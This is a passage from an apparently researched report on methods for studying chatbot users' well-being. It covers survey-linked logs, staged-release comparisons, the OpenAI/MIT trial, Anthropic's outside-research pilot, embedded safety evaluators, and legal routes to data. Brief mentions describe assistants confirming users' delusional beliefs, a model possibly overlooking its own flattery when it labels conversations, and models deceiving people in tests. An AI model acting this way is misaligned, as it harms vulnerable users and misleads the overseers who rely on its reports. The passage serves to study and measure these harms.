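In the simplest survey-linked design, researchers survey users once and compare the users' answers with their usage records. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, part of a joint project between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature. OpenAI ran 25 automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, producing roughly 36 million labels for behaviors such as a user seeking emotional support or the assistant calling the user "honey".

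In November 2024, OpenAI also received 4,076 responses to an 11-question survey. Of these, 2,333 came from randomly selected voice users and 1,743 from "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. OpenAI linked survey answers to conversation labels only for power users who mostly spoke English, about 400 people.

Within this group, people who considered ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in a larger share of their conversations. This is evidence that the labels capture something users recognise in themselves, but it doesn't establish causation. Seeing ChatGPT as a friend may lead people to confide in it, confiding may create the feeling of friendship, or loneliness may lead to both.

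The survey also reached an unusual set of voice users, because OpenAI could show it only on the ChatGPT website, while the voice feature was at first available only on mobile devices. People who used ChatGPT only on a phone could not answer.

### Repeated measurements

OpenAI also followed about 6,000 power users over three months but did not survey them again. For each user and classifier, the researchers calculated the daily share of conversations flagged and fitted a straight line to the results. Among users with at least 14 days of activity, most lines were flat or sloped downwards, but a small group of users had lines that sloped upwards.

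The downward slopes could partly result from how OpenAI chose the users. They entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy use, so some may have been going through an unusual period and then returned to normal (regression to the mean). Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may bias the results. They also say they know too little about the users whose flags increased to tell whether the model or an event in their lives was responsible.

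Repeated surveys can fill in some of this missing information. In the other half of the project, a 28-day trial, participants answered questions about their well-being before, during and after. On average, they were less lonely at the end but socialised less with other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives the full account of the trial and warns that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show how people without a chatbot would have changed over the same four weeks.

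Regression to the mean affects surveys too. In the trial, the participants who socialised least at the start socialised slightly more by the end, on average. This happened even though people who socialised little at the start tended to use ChatGPT slightly more, and heavier users tended to socialise less by the end. Phang and colleagues suggest that the increase could be because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more typical one next time.

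Researchers can also build panels without a developer's help. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) collected 48,495 conversations from the 2025 histories of 82 US adults. In return, each participant immediately received a report on their usage statistics, main topics and any behaviour relevant to safety. The average was almost 600 conversations per person, enough to follow many individuals through a year. However, researchers can't go back and survey participants about how they felt at the time of earlier chats. Someone who joins in December can share their conversations from March, but has to rely on memory to report how lonely they were then.

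To avoid this, researchers have to recruit people early and keep in touch with them. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used histories from 2,626 paid US volunteers recruited through a company called Measure Protocol. The histories cover ChatGPT and Gemini from July to October 2025 and contain more than 1.1 million prompts. Researchers could survey such a panel every month while the histories accumulate.

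Researchers can use a browser extension to question users closer to the event. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants answered one question after using a chatbot and another when the extension detected related activity in their email. Someone who had asked for help with a difficult message might be happy with the draft at first but regret it once a reply arrived. With only eight participants over two weeks, the study tested the method but can't show how often people have such regrets.

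### Staged releases

A staged release adds the comparison that repeated surveys lack. If a developer gives a new feature to some users before others, the people still waiting show what would probably have happened without it. Researchers can then use a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (*E*₂ − *E*₁) − (*L*₂ − *L*₁).

Here *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the early group's average outcomes before and after it gets the feature, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the late group's averages at the same times.

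In an invented example, a developer releases a model that questions users' suspicions instead of agreeing with them. It gives the model to one group in March and to the other in May. Both groups fill in a questionnaire about suspicion of other people in February and April, with higher scores meaning more suspicion:

| Group | February | April | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early (new model in March) | 12.0 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
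| Late (old model until May) | 11.0 | 12.0 | +1.0 |

The estimated effect is −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5 points. A researcher who looked only at the early group, or who compared the two groups only in April, would have underestimated the benefit at 0.5 points. The first approach would have missed whatever made the late group more suspicious, perhaps a news story about surveillance, and the second would have missed that the early group was more suspicious to begin with.

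The method assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the new model the early group's average would have changed by the same amount as the late group's. If the early group were paying subscribers who follow the news less, and their score would have risen by only 0.2 without the new model, the true effect would be −0.7, less than half the size of the estimate. This could easily happen, because developers choose who gets a feature first for commercial and technical reasons. For example, when Advanced Voice Mode was available only on phones, comparing phone users with website users would have required assuming that loneliness follows the same trend in both groups.

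Surveys from several months before the release provide a partial check. If the two groups' scores rose and fell together from October to February, they might well have continued to without the release. But the check can't detect something that affects only one group after the release, such as a price rise for subscribers in March. The estimate is also unreliable if people can choose to join the early group, because those who sign up to try a new model may already be changing how they use the assistant.

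This method can use different people in each survey, but following the same people makes the estimate more precise. If scores have a standard deviation of σ and a person's two scores have a correlation of *r*, the change in one person's score has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − *r*)). With 2,000 people per group, a σ of 8 and an *r* of 0.7 (all invented numbers), the estimate's 95% margin of error is about 0.4 points. With a fresh sample of 2,000 for each of the four averages, it would be about 0.7 points.

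If the developer chooses the early group at random, the staged release is a randomised experiment, and there is no reason to expect the groups' trends to differ except by chance.

### Random assignment

The OpenAI and MIT trial used random assignment from the start. The researchers recruited 2,539 US adults through CloudResearch, a site for research participants, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They offered $100 to anyone who completed the study, and 981 people did.

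Each participant received a chatbot account set to text only, a formal and neutral voice, or a more expressive and engaging voice. Each also received one of three tasks: discuss a set personal topic every day, discuss a set impersonal topic, or talk about anything. An average of 109 people completed the study in each of the nine groups. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", which covers compulsive use that interferes with daily life.

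The researchers assigned the settings and tasks at random, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the daily minimum. Their daily averages ranged from about one minute to 28 minutes. The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. This is a correlation because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. The analysis accounted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

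The association was also small. One standard deviation more time spent per day went with a loneliness score 0.03 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, and an emotional dependence score 0.10 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5.

Even the comparison of voice with text is only partly experimental. Fang and colleagues report that users of either voice were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT. But the setting affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Holding time constant therefore resembles the earlier mistake of adjusting for birth weight when studying the effects of smoking. If an engaging voice keeps people talking and longer conversations do harm, the adjusted comparison leaves that harm out. A developer deciding whether to offer the voice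 would also want the unadjusted comparison, which includes the effect of the extra time.

Fang and colleagues found that the apparent benefits of voice faded among heavy users. This result also depends on how much time participants chose to spend. People who choose to talk to a neutral voice for 20 minutes a day may differ from people who choose to type for 20 minutes.

| Finding | What the researchers assigned | What kind of evidence it is |
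|---|---|---|
| People given a voice used ChatGPT for longer than people given text | Voice or text | Experimental, among those who finished |
| At equal time, voice users were less lonely and dependent | Voice or text, but not time | Partly experimental |
| Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent | Nothing | Correlation |
| People who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it | Nothing | Correlation |
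| Participants were less lonely after four weeks | Nothing | Change over time with no comparison group |

In an exploratory analysis by Fang and colleagues, participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended the study lonelier and more dependent. The researchers assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice at random rather than letting participants choose, which makes this closer to an experimental result. But they examined many relationships, and some of those will appear significant by chance. Another team would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on it.

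The trial and the usage logs disagree about voice, which shows why random assignment is useful. In a preliminary analysis of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most of OpenAI's emotional labels appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text conversations. In the trial, where participants could not choose between voice and text, voice users did not clearly show more emotional behaviour than text users, and Fang and colleagues found the most emotional content in text. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. A researcher with only the logs might have concluded that voice makes people emotional. The trial's set tasks could also explain part of the disagreement, since people who have to talk to a chatbot every day may show less emotion than people who want to.

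The design also makes some harms harder to detect. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so any effect that appeared in the first few days became part of the starting value. Four weeks may be too short to reveal a harm that builds up over months.

Researchers can run experiments without an AI developer's help by building their own chat service on top of existing models. For *Talk2AI* (2026), researchers at the University of Trento put a chat window and surveys on one website and assigned each participant a topic and a model. This approach lets researchers control the model and the outcome measures, but conversations held for a study may differ from those people have at home.

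### Panel size for rare harms

A panel of this size can be used to study loneliness and dependence because every participant has a score. Rare conditions are much harder to study. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimates, a random panel of 4,000 would contain about three of them (4,000 × 0.0007 = 2.8), with a 6% chance of containing none. For the 981 people who completed the trial, the chance of including none would be about 50%.

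Following the 4,000 people for 12 weeks could raise the total to about 34, but only if different people showed signs every week.

Comparing two versions of an assistant requires a far larger panel. Suppose the old model leaves 0.07% of users with such signs in the week of the final survey, and a safer one would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

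*n* ≈ 7.8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. With 0.0007 and 0.00035, this gives about 67,000 people per group. If participants dropped out as often as they did in the OpenAI and MIT trial, the researchers would have to recruit about 350,000, and paying $100 to each person who finished would cost over $13 million.

The usual solution is oversampling, which means deliberately including more of the people likely to be affected. Phang and colleagues oversampled by usage when they followed power users. Hicke and Tomlinson selected about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and another 250 with 50 or more, because a simple random sample would have contained few frequent users. To study delusions, a developer could oversample users whom a classifier has flagged.

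Suppose 700 of a developer's million users have delusions, and a classifier flags 1,500 users, including 560 of the 700. If the developer invites all 1,500 to join a panel and a fifth agree, the panel gains 300 flagged members, of whom about 112 have delusions. A random panel of 300 would probably include no one with delusions. The developer can add 2,000 unflagged users for comparison and weight the results to represent all users, counting each flagged member as 5 people and each unflagged member as about 500.

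Following these 112 people could show how delusions develop, but only the kinds that the classifier detects. Many would probably improve after joining anyway, because the classifier flagged them during a bad week. To test whether a new model helps, researchers would have to compare flagged users who get it with flagged users who don't.

### The ethics of inviting flagged users

To invite people honestly, the developer would have to tell them that software had scanned their conversations and flagged them as possibly delusional. The man who thinks his neighbours are watching him could reasonably take this as proof that someone was watching him. A vague invitation would avoid alarming him, but he would agree to take part without knowing why the developer had chosen him.

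A developer could send flagged and randomly chosen users the same letter asking for their consent and explaining that it had selected some recipients by automated analysis of their chats. Recipients couldn't tell from the letter alone whether they had been flagged. But someone in the middle of a psychotic episode may still be unable to weigh up what they are agreeing to.

Phang and colleagues believe that users should be told about experiments on emotional well-being and should choose whether to join. This rules out the easiest design, in which a developer randomly assigns users different models without telling them and studies the effects. The objection is stronger for flagged users, because the comparison group would keep using a model that researchers suspect is making them worse. A trial would be easier to defend if nobody yet knew which of two models was safer and the researchers agreed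 beforehand to stop once the answer was clear.

Researchers also need to plan how they will respond to what they might learn. Fang and colleagues gave participants details of mental health services in the consent form and after every survey, and watched for extreme use. Researchers following flagged users would also have to decide who contacts a participant whose answers suggest a danger to themselves or others. They can't settle all of this through consent. *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, by Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg, surveys people's willingness to join research on chatbot conversations and recommends that ethics boards enforce safeguards even though participants' views vary.

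### Who joins, who leaves and who changes

Most participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial had little experience with the kinds of use that worry safety researchers. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot such as Replika. After the first week, participants' average score for problematic use was 1.20, close to the minimum of 1. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who already spend hours a day with a chatbot.

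Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but the groups can become different as people leave. The 981 participants who finished were 39% of those recruited. The researchers excluded people who missed too many daily tasks or surveys, or who didn't keep to their assigned setting. All nine groups ended up with at least 99 people, so no group lost far more members than the others, but different kinds of people may have left each group.

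Suppose two groups of 250 people use different versions of a chatbot, and both versions are equally harmful: 50 people in each group become dependent. Everyone in the first group finishes the study, but in the second group, 25 of the dependent people grow ashamed of their use and leave. The measured rate of dependence is then 20% in the first group (50 of 250) and 11% in the second (25 of 225), so the second version looks safer because half the people it harmed are no longer counted. To limit this problem, researchers can analyse everyone they assigned to a group, keep surveying people who stop using the product, and check whether those who left had different scores in their last survey from those who stayed.

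Taking part in a study can also change how people behave. *PromptMirror*, a project at the Technical University of Munich, gave science and engineering students a dashboard of their own chatbot use. The students had often misjudged how they used chatbots, and some set goals for changing their habits after seeing the data. *AI-Wrapped*'s reports to participants could have a similar effect. The first donation would be unaffected because it contains conversations from before people signed up, but if the same people donated again the next year, the reports could have influenced their newer conversations.

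Frequent survey questions may also change how people behave. A person who has to rate their loneliness every week may start to notice it and call a friend. If all groups answer the same questions, a trial can still compare them fairly, but a chatbot may affect people under observation differently from everyone else. A developer could estimate the surveys' influence by surveying some panel members weekly and others, chosen at random, only at the beginning and end. If the two sets of members used the assistant differently, the surveys would be the likely reason.

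### What linkage costs in privacy

To find out whether people become more suspicious over a year, researchers have to keep the identifier that links each person's records for the whole year. During that time, anyone who obtains both the records and the key to the identifiers can learn who the participants are.

Joining a user's survey answers to his conversations also creates a record more sensitive than either alone. If the man had enrolled, his survey answers would record that he slept four hours a night and trusted nobody, and his 41 conversations would contain the street, the van and the neighbours' names. Together they would amount to a psychiatric case file, though no doctor had written it and the rules that protect medical records might not apply.

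OpenAI limited these risks in its analysis of ordinary users. Classifiers processed the conversations without human review, and the researchers stored only the resulting labels. They used the identifier only to link labels with survey answers. But they couldn't read a conversation to learn why someone's behaviour had changed. Hicke and Tomlinson worked under similar restrictions and published only figures that combined data from more than 200 users. A study with that rule couldn't publish any figures for a group of 112 people with delusions.

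In the trial, participants explicitly consented to researchers analysing their individual conversations. OpenAI removed identifying details before sending the data to MIT. The researchers could therefore study the conversations much more closely, but the participants had agreed to talk to ChatGPT for research and could decide what to tell it.

Storing the records separately offers some protection while still allowing them to be linked. The developer could hold the conversations, a university the survey answers, and a third organisation the key that matches them. The researchers would then receive labels and scores under a code that neither the developer nor the university could trace to a user on its own. However, the developer could still recognise a user if the combined file included the dates and number of their conversations.

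## Getting access: what developers must supply and on what terms

Splitting a panel's records between a developer, a university and a third organisation works only if the developer agrees. Researchers can do some other studies without asking it. But for many questions the developer has to run the analysis or change its product, and each extra task gives it another chance to refuse, delay or shape the research.

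### What each kind of access requires

| Route | What the developer must do | What it can refuse, shape or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Nothing | Future collection, if the data comes from a service built on its models |
| Customers' own logs | Keep the logging its product already has | Which events and fields the logs contain |
| Data donation | Let users export their history | What the export includes and how soon it arrives |
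| Research interface | Publish statistics or let outsiders run queries | The categories, the level of detail and the release date |
| Outsiders' questions run inside the company | Run the questions and review the results | Who takes part, what they ask and which results they receive |
| Records joined to surveys | Contact users and match their answers to their records | Whom it invites and which records it links |
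| Randomised trial in the real product | Give different users different versions | Which versions it compares, and whether it changes them midway |

Even the least demanding routes depend a little on the developer. OpenAI could stop new WildChat conversations by closing the account of the service that collects them, though it couldn't recall those already published. Donated histories contain only what the developer puts in the export file. If the file left out message times, a researcher with all 41 of the man's conversations could not put them in order. Business customers decide which logs to keep, but a company that runs a companion app has its own reasons not to share records of distressed users.

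OpenAI Signals is a limited research interface. Anyone can download its monthly statistics, but OpenAI chose the topics, and outsiders can't add one for persecutory beliefs.

Surveys and experiments require the most help from developers. OpenAI could show its survey of voice users only on the ChatGPT website, and an outside team joining the survey would have had to accept that limit. Anthropic Insights draws a new random sample for each study, and Anthropic would revisit its privacy threat model before supporting research that follows the same people over time. In a randomised trial, a developer has to give some users a version that may turn out to be worse for them, and it risks publishing proof that its product caused harm.

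### Anthropic's 2026 pilot

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company analyzed its own usage data to answer outside researchers' questions. Anthropic believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The partners were Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR.

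The partnerships began in February 2026. Each team proposed its research questions, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped turn them into questions that Claude could answer about each conversation. Anthropic says this help was technical. The company assessed the proposals for legal risk but did not steer them towards flattering results.

Anthropic then drew a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations for each team from a fixed period in April and May. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats, and METR studied sessions with Claude Code. All users had Free, Pro or Max plans, and those in METR's sample had also agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. The pilot excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it can't show how Claude behaves in products other companies have built on it, or how people use it through an employer's account.

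The outside teams tried out their questions on WildChat before they received any results from Claude data. Anthropic's own researchers normally refine their questions over several weeks by looking at real results and trying again. Anthropic considered this unworkable for the outside teams because each attempt on Claude data would have needed another privacy review. WildChat is public, so the teams could try a question on it as often as they liked.

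The rehearsal misled them because WildChat leans towards casual and creative use. Suppose a researcher asks, "How does the user react when the first answer disappoints?" On WildChat, many users want stories, and most of the answers might fall under "asks for a rewrite". On Claude, a user whose program has failed may paste in an error message without comment, and the model might describe that as frustration. Without the text, the researcher couldn't catch the mistake. WildChat was an even poorer rehearsal for METR, because chats with a model don't resemble sessions in which an agent edits files and runs commands.

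After the full runs, Anthropic's staff read every group description before sharing it. They altered or removed descriptions that showed how users had got around Claude's safeguards, but kept most descriptions of what people had tried to misuse it for. The teams received a brief reason for each change. Anthropic reports how much of the grouped data this affected:

| Team | Groups altered or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
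|---|---:|---:|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures exclude the badly phrased question for which Anthropic withheld all the results. The missing groups account for small shares, but they are not a random selection. Their absence would hardly affect a study of how people feel when they use Claude, but a study of how people defeat its safeguards could lose most of its evidence.

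The teams had about 60 days to analyse their results and send Anthropic a first write-up. Anthropic reviewed the write-ups for accuracy and asked for some corrections to the descriptions of its tool. Anthropic published its own account on 26 August, about six months after the partnerships began.

Anthropic admits that the pilot was slow by an AI company's standards and took a lot of resources. The company paid for the full runs, its lawyers and privacy staff reviewed each study, and its researchers worked with all three teams. Six months is too long to wait for a university group that wants to investigate a sudden rise in reports of delusions. Anthropic would also struggle to give fifty groups this much attention. It has invited other researchers to express interest but has not yet decided how many studies it can support.

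### What the three teams found

The Stanford team studied how people divide work with Claude and found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated a consequential task, meaning one that affects others or is hard to undo. They were most likely to do so when seeking professional guidance, particularly about law or money. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly give AI low-stakes tasks and keep consequential ones for themselves.

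That share depends on how broadly Claude applied the definition, since even an email to a colleague affects someone else. The team also found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. Conversations often end before the user does anything with the output, so Claude may sometimes have had to guess how it was used. Friction between users and Claude was common but often helped, for example by making people clarify what they wanted.

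In early results from the Oxford team, users were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, and became more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. They seemed satisfied when it simply helped. States such as absorption, frustration and enjoyment were also related to one another in much the same way as in a separate study of everyday internet browsing.

Claude judged both the user's mood and its own behaviour from the same text, which could account for some of the match between them. A model that has just read a warm reply may be more likely to describe the user as happy. The results also don't show which came first. A refusal may make a user argumentative, or Claude may disagree more with a user who is already argumentative.

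METR is estimating how much time coding agents save by comparing how long tasks took with different Claude models to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Preliminary results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones. METR also tested Claude's estimates on tasks from an earlier study of software developers, and the estimates correlated with the developers' actual times.

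A correlation shows that Claude can tell longer tasks from shorter ones, but its estimates can still be wrong. If Claude guessed ten hours for every five-hour task and two hours for every one-hour task, the correlation would be perfect, but METR would overestimate every saving. This error would cancel out if METR compared how many times faster two models are, provided that people gave both models similar tasks. Anthropic chose a sampling period that spanned a model release so that METR could make this comparison. But users decided when to switch models and may have kept their hardest problems for the new one.

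Stanford's full write-up is public. Anthropic's account still described the Oxford and METR papers as unfinished in early December 2026, more than three months after Anthropic had published their early results.

### How independent the research was

The agreements limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Otherwise the teams could publish whatever they found, including results that embarrassed the company. Anthropic also released the exact results each team received, so other researchers can check the analysis and draw their own conclusions.

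These are strong terms for the write-ups, but Anthropic had more control over the earlier stages. It chose partners with expertise it lacked, from among groups it already knew and trusted to tolerate the problems of a pilot. Its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on which data to share. Most importantly, Claude labelled conversations about Claude, and nobody outside the company could compare the labels with the text. If Claude tended to overlook its own flattery, for example, the error would have affected all three teams' results, and publishing the group totals would not reveal it.

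The early results include little that Anthropic would have wanted to suppress, so its promise to allow unwelcome findings has barely been tested. METR's proposal resembled Anthropic's own study of expertise in Claude Code, and Anthropic put METR in touch with its economists. Anthropic thinks this improved both projects, but it also means that agreement between the two studies would be weaker evidence than if the teams had had no contact.

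Social media researchers had a similar dispute over Meta's studies of the 2020 US election. Meta worked with outside academics on experiments that changed what consenting users saw on Facebook and Instagram. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project and assessed it in *Independence by permission*, a 2023 article in *Science*. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the project as a model. Meta's employees controlled the data and knew what it contained, so the academics depended on them even to learn what questions they could ask of it.

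Under the project's rules, the academics took no payment from Meta, registered their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over their papers' conclusions. These rules address the charge that Meta could rewrite the findings, but not Wagner's objection about who decides what outsiders can study. The publication rights in Anthropic's pilot don't address that objection either.

A company's control over its product can also affect a study, even when the researchers are free to write what they like. In 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to Facebook's news feed during the election experiment that compared the feed's ranking algorithm with chronological order. The experiment could still show how the two differed in those months, but not necessarily how they differ when Meta runs its usual algorithm. An AI developer that updated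 its model during a trial would create the same problem.

Outside teams could gain more independence without seeing private chats. A developer could let them draw a random sample of labels, have its own staff check those labels against the chats, and publish the error rates. It could also reserve some places for researchers it has no existing relationship with and have an outside panel select those researchers.

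### What the law can compel

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. Companies normally have one month to respond, with up to two more for complex requests. Under certain conditions, a separate right to data portability lets people obtain a machine-readable copy of data they have provided. The donors in Karnam and colleagues' study requested their histories under EU law.

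These rights belong to users, so a researcher can ask a thousand people to request their data but can't demand a random sample of everyone's. The right to a copy may cover more than an ordinary export, because it can include what a developer has inferred about a person as well as what the person typed. The man with the neighbours, for example, could ask whether the developer had flagged him for delusions. The developer might object that the answer would reveal trade secrets or help people evade its safeguards, so a study built on such requests could involve long disputes.

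Article 40 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives researchers approved by a national regulator the right to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission designates these services, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing the data over would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

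The law does not clearly cover chatbots. It defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, but most chatbot conversations are private. A chatbot that searches the web can resemble a search engine, but designating it as one might not cover conversations that involve no search. Researchers have a clearer case for access when a chatbot is part of a designated platform, as Grok is on X. The EU's AI Act does not solve this problem, because it gives the Commission, rather than researchers, the power to evaluate general-purpose models and demand information about them.

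Terms of service can restrict research that the law would otherwise allow. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid users from automatically extracting data or output. This hinders researchers who send a chatbot thousands of test messages or collect shared conversations in bulk more than those who accept donated chat histories. A researcher who breaks such terms risks losing the account the study depends on, even if the company never sues.

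### What embedded evaluators may see

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's plan gives some evaluators far more access than the pilot did. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools broadly similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

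METR doesn't need approval to publish, but Anthropic can redact certain information, including customer data. That exception suggests that METR may come across customer data in its work, but it doesn't establish that METR can sample Claude conversations and study the people in them.

Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Only METR has the highest level. Evaluators at the middle level can also publish without approval, but those at the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

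Anthropic's update says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Its choice of the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator fits poorly with this. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

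METR has already used its freedom to publish a finding that was awkward for a developer. From 12 August to 29 October, it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using staff interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at nearly twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The finding was awkward because Anthropic's chief executive had recently called for slower development.

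But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but must trust METR's reading of it.

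OpenAI's programme is narrower. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Depending on the assessment, they may see versions of models saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They may also talk to some of the staff responsible.

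Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can examine a handful of models, selected tests of those models' behaviour, and many transcripts from training and evaluation runs. Transluce describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests OpenAI declined.

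Critics agree that OpenAI has not delivered what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

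Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can limit what assessors examine and sets different terms for each. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned investigations but agrees that the access falls short of Altman's pledge.

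For questions about users, the more important limit is that none of the assessments is described as using a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Transluce's transcripts come from training and testing, and the published descriptions of the other assessments also concern models and safeguards. An assessor could find that a model deceives people in tests and still not know how often it deceives ChatGPT's users.

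Even broad access is of limited use if investigators have too little time. When METR and another nonprofit investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI first gave their three researchers two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six days. According to Mother Jones, the researchers had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a person's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' reports often missed key details or were wrong.

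## Choosing and combining the forms for one study

A researcher who knows which records answer a question can ask for far less material than the Hugging Face investigators had to sort through. In this table, "yes" means a form can answer that kind of question by itself, "with" is followed by what the researcher must add, and "no" means no simple addition would be enough.

| Form | Prevalence | Causal | Longitudinal | Discovery | Privacy cost | Developer cooperation |
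|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts | With a random sample and a tested codebook | With random assignment | With a stable user label | Yes | High, including for people the user mentions | None for public or donated chats, full for a random sample |
| Classifier flags | With human checks of flagged and unflagged records | With random assignment | With a stable user label and a fixed definition | No | Medium: software scans everyone, and labels can be sensitive | Full |
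| Cluster summaries | No | No | No | Yes | Low for what the developer releases | Full |
| Agent telemetry | Yes, for actions | With random assignment | With a stable user label | With tool-call arguments | Medium, or high with arguments | Little for customers' own logs, full across customers |
| Survey-linked panels | With weighting, for common outcomes only | With random assignment | Yes | With open questions or transcripts | High, but users consent | None with donated histories, full to assign versions |
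| User reports | No | No | With repeated follow-up | Yes | Medium, including for people who never agreed | None |

None of the six forms, not even a panel, can answer a causal question on its own. They record what happened, but a causal answer also depends on how the developer decided who received which version of the product. With random assignment, even a simple count of flags can show an effect that years of linked chats and surveys may not show without it.

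Cluster summaries can't answer prevalence questions, even though every group comes with an exact size. Published results can mix these groups with classifier counts, which are tallies of fixed answers. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by the Stanford team in Anthropic's pilot, reports 891 "clusters". These include five categories for how consequential a task is, which can support a rate, and 185 groups of similar user requests, whose sizes are much less reliable.

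A monthly series of flag counts doesn't follow individual users over time, though it may look longitudinal. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026), a study of Bing Copilot, found that differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times as large as changes within individuals. A small shift in who uses a product could therefore affect the counts more than everything its existing users learn.

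### Defining what to count

Suppose the developer of the man's assistant is about to release a new model. A researcher wants to know whether the new model changes how often the assistant confirms delusional beliefs, and whether users come to harm. All numbers in this design are invented unless a source is given.

The researcher starts with the neighbour's letter, a few dozen other reports, and transcripts from users who consent to share them. Nobody can tell from a transcript whether someone really is watching the man, so the definition should describe the assistant's reply instead of the man's state of mind. It might read: "The user says that a real person or organisation is watching or plotting against them, the conversation contains no good evidence of this, and the assistant says or implies that it is true." With this definition, the developer also doesn't have to store a label saying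 that he may be ill.

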